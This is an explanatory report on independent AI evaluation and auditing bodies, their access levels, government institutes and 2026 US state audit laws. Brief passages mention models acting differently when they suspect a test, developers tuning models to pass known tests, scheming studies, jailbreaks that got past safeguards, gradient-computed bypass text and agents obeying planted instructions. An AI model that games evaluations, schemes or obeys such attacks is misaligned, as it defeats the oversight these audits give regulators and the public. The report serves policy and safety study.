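# Independent AI Evaluation Bodies: Institutions, Audit Access and Accreditation

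## What is an independent AI evaluation body, and what does it examine?

An independent AI evaluation body is an organisation that tests an AI developer's models, or checks its safety practices, from outside the company. These bodies include government institutes, non-profits, start-ups, consultancies and certification firms. They deal mostly with frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and look mostly for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For years developers took part voluntarily, but that has begun to change. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists four US states that passed laws on outside verification or auditing between April and September 2026: California, Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia. The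 Illinois law will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

### From a test to an accredited auditor

Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation are different jobs. For example, suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses requests for help in making a dangerous virus. A tester writes 500 such requests. Some are blunt, some pose as homework or fiction, and some break the job into harmless-looking steps. The model refuses 485 of them, or 97 percent. The tester has carried out an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.

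The refusal rate alone does not show whether the claim is true, because the fifteen failures could be trivial or could include a dangerous recipe, and somebody has to decide what rate is good enough. An auditor compares the result with a stated criterion, such as a promise in the developer's safety framework (its published rules for limiting severe risks) that the model will refuse at least 99 percent of a defined set of requests. She then examines how the company reached its announced result: who picked the test requests, whether engineers had trained the model on them, whether anyone dropped an unfavourable run, and who approved the release. Finally, she issues a written finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for such a practice by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, defines an audit similarly, as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records,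 technologies and claims. An audit against a law or the developer's own framework is called a compliance audit.

A certificate states that a named product or company meets a named standard, so a customer can check a favourable finding at a glance. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can already get one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that insures AI risks. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's data controls, with a certificate called AIUC-1, which involves technical tests of the agent and a retest every quarter.

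An accreditor assesses whether the auditor is any good, which none of this shows. It examines the auditor's competence, methods and financial ties, and it can withdraw its recognition. It does not need access to the model.

A complete system has four roles. A standard-setter writes down what developers must achieve and how to check it, an accreditor decides who may do the checking, an auditor does the checking, and the developer responds to the findings. In American finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) fills the first two roles. Congress created this non-profit in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to set standards for auditing public companies and to inspect and discipline the audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Kalkar and colleagues call the equivalent a designation and oversight body. It would choose and supervise independent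 verification organizations (IVOs), the name in US laws and bills for private auditors that a government designates or licenses.

For AI, the upper links barely exist. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field had no standard for a rigorous audit. Desai makes the same complaint about that month's White House accord, in which AI companies promised outside assessments without any rule on who may conduct them. Desai has a stake in the matter as the head of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. But Anthropic, an AI developer, concedes much the same in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what information evaluators working inside a company should have or how they should report.

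Definitions of "third party" also vary. *FLARE-AI* (2026) separates first-party evaluation, which a company does in-house, from second-party evaluation, done under contract, and third-party evaluation, done by independents. Under this definition, a firm that the developer hires is never a third party. Brundage and colleagues, like most people in this debate, use the term more loosely. They count an auditor as a third party if it is genuinely independent of the developer, and they treat payment by the developer as a conflict to manage.

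### A model, a product or a company

The virus claim also doesn't specify whether it covers a model, a product or a company. A model is the trained network on its own. A product is that network plus instructions, filters, tools and account checks. The company's staff decide what to test, what to release and who may access the most capable versions.

A model and the product built on it can behave differently. The model might explain how to culture a virus, while a filter in the product blocks the answer. Evaluators therefore like to test both the version customers use and a "helpful-only" version with minimal safeguards, which shows what the model can answer when it doesn't refuse. The product test indicates what a customer could get, while the helpful-only test is closer to what someone could get by stealing the model and removing its safeguards. Neither test shows how well the company protects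 the model from theft or whether its own researchers use an unfiltered version, so someone has to examine the company as well.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to infer one of these from another, and they want audits to cover the whole organisation, including systems it never releases. When they surveyed the field in January 2026, they found that outside assessments focused on models, especially their capabilities. They knew of none that explicitly assessed a frontier company's safety culture.

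Kalkar and colleagues argue instead for evaluating AI where it is used. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside check. In their view, a finding holds for one version, in one setting, for stated uses, and it lapses when the developer ships an update. They object that current plans for IVOs focus on frontier models and catastrophic risk and neglect everyday harm. Brundage and colleagues argue that a safer model improves every product that other firms build on it, so the developer is the most efficient place to start, though they accept that high-risk uses will need their own checks. The two groups disagree about where scarce auditors should work first. That choice affects what access auditors need, since auditing a hiring tool requires very different information from auditing a frontier laboratory.

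### Four kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the vocabulary for what an auditor can see.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, usually through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The test with 500 virus requests requires only this level of access.

Grey-box access also shows the auditor part of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word or the full text of its reasoning before it answered. The auditor might find that when the model refused, the opening words of a helpful answer were almost as probable as "I can't". Or the reasoning might include a remark that the request looks like a test. In that case, the 97 percent refusal rate could overstate how often the model refuses real users.

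White-box access gives an auditor full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), activations (the values it computes while handling a request) and gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output). The auditor can use gradients to calculate text that gets past the model's refusals, whereas a black-box tester has to find such text by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on examples of compliance. If the model gives competent virology advice after a short run of fine-tuning, it already had that knowledge when it was refusing.

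Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documents, logs, the company's own test results and its staff. Here the auditor might find the 500 test requests in the training data, or an email in which a safety researcher objected to the release. Brundage and colleagues list many such sources, including records of computing use, board minutes, approval emails, interviews with executives and even casual conversations with employees.

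Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, and white-box access includes everything in grey-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor could have all of a model's weights without seeing any of the developer's emails. The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count custom fine-tuning and helpful-only models as outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights. Readers learn little from a report that mentions only "white-box access", which is why Casper and colleagues insist that auditors disclose exactly what access they had and which methods they used.

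According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the start of 2026 had only black-box access, the lowest level, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a March 2026 pilot as the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access to a developer's live internal systems.

### Who does the work

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A small number of private organizations also specialize in evaluation. METR, the non-profit that ran the March pilot, assesses how capable frontier models are and what risks follow. SecureBio works on biological risk, and Irregular has evaluated the cyberattack skills of OpenAI's models. Apollo Research has run pilots with OpenAI on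 scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave and has examined whether they act differently depending on who they think is asking.

When a developer gives these groups access, they can check the company's claims about its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) compared one such claim with a private version of the company's report and other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review is much closer to an audit than to a test score, because METR assessed a written claim and partly agreed with it.

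Larger firms have started to enter the field. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Schellman and the accountants have decades of experience checking records and controls, but much less experience attacking language models. Desai thinks technical evaluators and assurance professionals each lack the other's expertise, and that neither background alone qualifies anyone to assess a whole AI system.

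AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, mostly researches auditing standards and lobbies for demand for audits, but does not sell them. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years, co-founded it in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026, alongside an auditing proposal he had written with dozens of co-authors. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million and had no interest in conducting audits itself. Brundage is less categorical in *The Launch of AVERI*, where he says the institute is "not trying to be the auditors exactly" but plans some pilot audits to show what is possible. AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Brundage rates AEF-1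 as an early "bronze standard". AVERI's donors include current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, and the insurer AIUC, which has a commercial interest in seeing audits spread.

### Why outsiders, and what remains in dispute

Without outside checks, AI developers judge their own systems, and Brundage and colleagues see two problems with that. A company's staff may miss dangers because they share the same assumptions, and even staff who see a danger work under pressure to ship. As evidence that outsiders help, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by UK AISI and CAISI, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

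Some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors if companies published it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting evaluators see what the public cannot. The drawback is that the public may not be able to check an evaluator's conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and free to disagree.

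*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers also still decide who gets access and in what form. Kalkar and colleagues add that developers largely control what gets tested, who pays and what is made public. This control leads to two disputes that recur throughout the subject.

Proposals differ on who should evaluate AI developers. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire experts and keep pace, and that regulators who also did all the auditing would hold too much power. But private auditors may depend on the companies they examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a separate body to handle both accreditation and funding, because developers now choose their own assessors.

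The other disagreement is over how much access evaluators need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works on any model, shows how the actual system behaves, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can cover only a small fraction of possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test can tune the model to pass it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since the necessary minimum can still be too little for a particular audit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports firm academic agreement that deeper access permits more scrutiny. There is less agreement on how much access a given finding requires and how to grant it safely. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the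 AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks for access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that even this can be inadequate if it comes as a pile of files, because auditors need people to talk to more than documents. But he also worries about auditors who get a badge and a desk and start going to staff drinks on Fridays. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called that setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

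## How do government AI institutes differ in powers and access?

Most government AI institutes have no legal right to access a model. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test what developers agree to show them, and neither can stop a release. The EU AI Office can demand documents and access, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can press a company to withdraw a model by threatening a fine. The US government forced two models offline in June 2026, but CAISI had little to do with it.

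### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research group inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute sets out its powers, so it has to ask developers for their models. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That works out at a little under $90 million and about 100 people.

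AI companies have described some of the access UK AISI gets. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes a long collaboration on its safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the monitor that screens conversations for danger. It sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed some of its engineering and filters in response. This was grey-box access, with some outside-the-box information about how the safeguards worked. OpenAI did not mention sharing model weights.

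The institute also publishes some of its results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes its tests of the Anthropic model whose hacking skill had alarmed governments that April. The model succeeded on 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that it could break into a well-guarded company. An evaluator needs only black-box access and a set of hacking tools to run this kind of test, but building a realistic network to attack is hard.

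Transformer credits UK AISI with routinely finding vulnerabilities that other agencies miss. The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

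None of this guarantees the institute access to new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one, and the institute had no legal means of requiring access.

The US government's own framework for testing models may stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That would explain the refusals, but it is only a guess. The government finished the framework in August and kept it secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists whether it contains such a restriction among the unknowns.

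### CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the same core mission. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but many people still call it CAISI.

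The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and malign influence. Congress has never written these duties into law.

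CAISI does all this with very little money. House members (2026) noted in an April letter that Congress had given NIST $1.85 billion, of which CAISI got $10 million. Transformer estimates that a $10 million loan spread over two years brings CAISI's 2026 funds to about $15 million. Gold, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, put its staff at roughly 30.

In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Under its agreement with OpenAI, CAISI's staff found two flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, the company's product for carrying out tasks on the web. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day.

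CAISI needed no agreement with the developer for its best-known public evaluation, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download its models' weights. CAISI could therefore run the models on its own computers. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three of them with American models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely, on average, to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI was comparing foreign products with domestic ones for a government that wants the domestic ones to win, which is a reason to check its choice of tests. Outsiders can do so because they can download the same weights.

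### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the main roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order requires consultation with Commerce, through the director of NIST, but does not mention CAISI.

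The agencies had 60 days to set up the process. They first build classified benchmarks of how well a model can hack, and choose a threshold. The NSA's director then decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a new model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before first releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order describes the framework as voluntary and rules out using it to create a licence or permit.

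Thirty days was a compromise between the 90 days allowed in a May draft and the 14 days some people in the industry wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

The order does not specify what kind of access the government gets. Defense One's (2026) report on the NSA's talks with AI companies notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside a government network, or using a model for security tests of classified networks. Only a copy on government computers would let the agency use the model without relying on the company's servers.

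The order is also narrow. Its benchmarks measure hacking, so it would not cover a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but hacked poorly. The 30 days run up to an external release, so they may never start for a model that a company never releases. *Under the Radar*, from the pro-administration think tank America First Policy Institute, estimates that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, so the government knows nothing about it. The order does let developers ask about models "under development", but it is unclear whether that includes any testing. The institute wants the government to get access as soon as a model matches the company's best.

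The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and no outsider is able to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess models against the standard. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take money from AI developers. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

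### How the US government blocked two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. On 12 June, after a demonstration that users could get past the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide either model to any foreign person. He relied on export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company took both models offline for everyone. According to the America First Policy Institute's timeline, Commerce eased the controls on 26 June and lifted them from Fable four days later.

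Also on 26 June, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that only customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying it had shared the names of its chosen partners with the government. It also said that it did not want this to become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

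The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal think tank, but the argument is made on both political sides. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day OpenAI limited its model. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that courts would quickly stop a formal permit scheme because the order cites no statute that could support one. Export controls do have a basis in statute, which may be why the government used them.

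Two cases in one month don't prove there is a settled system, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described approval before release as the administration's approach in December. The framework remains secret, so it is hard to say more. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August, and a month later Conner could not establish which models it covers or who has seen it.

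CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer found that this had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

### What has happened to CAISI since

The White House had already weakened CAISI before the ban. In April it removed CAISI's newly chosen leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May it had CAISI delete the announcement of the three new testing agreements. According to Gold's sources, the White House thought the announcement would conflict with the coming executive order. It also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings with other agencies.

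Reports then emerged in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He welcomed the NSA's expertise but wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

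The halt appears to be partial. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the first reports of the ban. CAISI may still be free to publish assessments of foreign models but not American ones. If so, the public would not see evaluations of models from the companies CAISI has agreements with.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director took over supervision. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP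 sources* (2026), based on the same Associated Press reporting, adds that the White House arrangement was informal. CAISI's legal position had not changed, but its staff now answered to officials whose decisions their tests might contradict.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's powers come from the 2024 AI Act and apply to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The heaviest duties fall on companies whose models have "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The powers formally belong to the Commission, which exercises most of them through the AI Office.

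Suppose the Office doubts a developer's claim that its model refuses to help people make viruses. It would start with Article 91, under which it can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The Commission then requests the technical documentation that the Act obliges the developer to keep, including test results, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

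If the documents don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also investigate a systemic risk under the article without showing that the documents were insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or versions of the model without safeguards. "Further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to include both, but a company could argue otherwise in court.

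If the evaluation shows that a trivial rewording gets past the model's refusals, the Commission can request under Article 93 that the company reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses access.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not require approval before release, so a developer can launch a model before answering the Commission's questions.

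A scientific panel supports the Office. Europe appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and this can trigger an evaluation. The panel itself cannot demand anything from a company, so it has to persuade the Commission to request any information it needs.

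The Act leaves the practical arrangements for evaluations, including how to choose the experts, to separate implementing rules. It does not require the Office to publish its findings, and it requires officials to protect trade secrets. Outsiders may therefore learn less from a compulsory European evaluation than from a voluntary British one.

The Office's staff also do much more than test models. In 2025 the Commission put their number at more than 125, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI in European industry. That year the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

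### South Korea, China and the wider network

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis and lets the science ministry demand documents and inspect a company's premises. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large developer could treat as a minor expense, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

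China has the strongest control over releases. Under rules from 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must file a security assessment with the authorities, who in practice decide whether the service may launch. Inspectors can also require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test their models with at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers at least 90 percent of the time. Many of the questions concern politically forbidden content, so a model can pass without being tested for its ability to hack. China's nearest equivalent to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research bodies with none of these powers.

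The Japanese and Singaporean institutes rely on cooperation, as the British one does. Germany has also established an AI security institute, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Several countries' institutes belong to an international network that started in November 2024 and has run joint tests to compare methods. Membership does not entitle a country to access another's models. CAISI and UK AISI also have their own agreement to share research and testing.

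### Trust or compulsion

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry; no statute | Part of the Commerce Department; no statute | AI Act |
| Money and staff | Almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff | About $15 million; roughly 30 people | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |
| Power to compel access | None | None | Documents, APIs, "further technical means", source code |
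| Access in practice | Models before release, versions with protections removed, a monitor's reasoning; reported refusals in September 2026 | Early access under voluntary agreements; downloadable weights of Chinese models | Powers in force only since August 2026 |
| Power over releases | None | None; Commerce used export controls in June 2026 | No approval before release; Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
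| Publication | Selected evaluations | Reported halt since June 2026, though an assessment of GLM-5.2 is listed | No duty to publish evaluations |

Voluntary access can be surprisingly good. OpenAI gave British testers access to unfinished safeguards and a monitor's private reasoning, which Article 92 does not specifically mention. The company benefited because skilled testers looked for flaws in its product at no charge and told it how to fix them. It also had little to fear from an institute that could not fine it. A regulator that can fine a company 3 percent of its turnover will probably deal more with the company's lawyers and less with its engineers.

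The developer can end such access, and is most tempted to do so when a test might delay an important launch or embarrass the company. Legal powers remove that problem but don't supply people who can do the testing. The EU's answer is to hire outside experts, who will need time to learn how a model works and will always know far less about it than the developer's own engineers. A company could obey every request from the Commission without volunteering where to look for problems.

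In the United States, different offices have the technical staff to test models and the power to block them. Some officials want to route testing through the NSA, which has more expertise in hacking. Others told Gold that only CAISI has the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that some tests require government involvement, such as checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public reasons for the decision and let companies challenge it in court. Several bills would enlarge CAISI or turn it into a regulator.

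More legal authority would not by itself make CAISI independent. A government institute's main advantage over a private auditor is that it doesn't need a developer's money, but it still answers to a government. The White House has been able to stop CAISI's publications, replace its leaders and redirect its staff without changing any law. UK AISI's closeness to the prime minister has so far helped it, but a future prime minister might want to use the institute for other purposes.

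The administration's newest plan relies on private auditors instead. The six companies that signed September's White House accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

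## Which laws now govern private AI auditors?

Four American states passed laws on outside verification in 2026, but only Illinois requires AI developers to hire an auditor. California's SB 813 has the state designate expert auditors, and its AB 1405 will require auditors to join a public register, but neither law requires developers to use them. Connecticut is setting up a voluntary pilot, and Virginia ordered a study. In the European Union, most leading developers have signed a voluntary code that calls for outside evaluators, while officially approved bodies check a separate group of high-risk products.

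Illinois will therefore have compulsory audits without approved auditors. California will have approved auditors, but its frontier developers won't have to hire them.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The law applies its heaviest duties to "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

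Much of the Illinois law follows California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Illinois also requires an independent audit. An early version of SB 53 required an annual independent audit, with access to any materials the auditor reasonably needed. The final law dropped this requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), so no outsider has to check that developers follow their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an outside check either, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes.

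The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the audit covers only the law's section on safety frameworks, which also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the separate duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, so a company could hide such an incident and still receive a clean audit report.

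The developer also writes the framework that the auditor checks. If the developer promised 99 percent refusals and the auditor found 97, as in the virus example, she would have to report this if she considered it a material deviation. If the developer had promised only to test for biological misuse before release, the same 97 percent would not be a deviation. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, such as capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the developer's internal use of its models, but it sets no maximum level of risk.

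The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Under this definition, an auditor would have no reason to examine a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants.

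#### Who may audit, and what they may see

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in specialists if it had done so before. The developer chooses the auditor, and no state agency has to approve the choice. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not tie payment to the result.

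The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors know what that means, but there is no agreed standard yet for a rigorous audit of frontier AI, so two competent firms could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have complied.

The law grants auditors broad but vaguely defined access. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. This should cover much outside-the-box access, such as approval records, raw test results and emails about a release.

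The Illinois law is less clear about whether auditors can access the model itself. A company could argue that a trained model is not "material", and the law does not mention running tests, fine-tuning or interviewing staff. If the auditor wanted to repeat the virus requests on a helpful-only version, she would have to argue that she couldn't assess compliance without it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, more explicitly gives auditors access to data and premises and requires platforms to answer their questions. The Illinois law also doesn't say who would settle a dispute over what is reasonably necessary, although the auditor could refuse to sign.

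The developer may impose security rules to protect its secrets or public safety, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking and copying. These limits are sensible for a document that explains how to culture a virus, but they would seriously hinder an audit if applied to thousands of pages of routine records.

#### What the public learns

The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. It must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, which should let readers notice if an auditor saw only documents.

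The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer decides what to redact, but only for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

The developer can also redact the report on the same grounds when the Attorney General or the state's emergency management agency asks for it. The law exempts unredacted reports held by these officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected them to receive some. But it doesn't clearly entitle them to an unredacted report, which is odd because the report is meant to help them enforce the law.

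Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Publicity and lawsuits may worry developers more. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court. It suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege before their first audit. A company that follows this advice could send more of its safety discussions through lawyers, which may make them harder for an auditor to access.

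The first audit reports will not appear soon, because the requirements to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, and the law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. A federal law could also replace the Illinois requirements before then. Illinois would let developers comply with a federal regime instead, but only if it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

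### California's designated verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The new requirements are for auditors, so the phrase "new audit requirements" in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) is misleading. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California.

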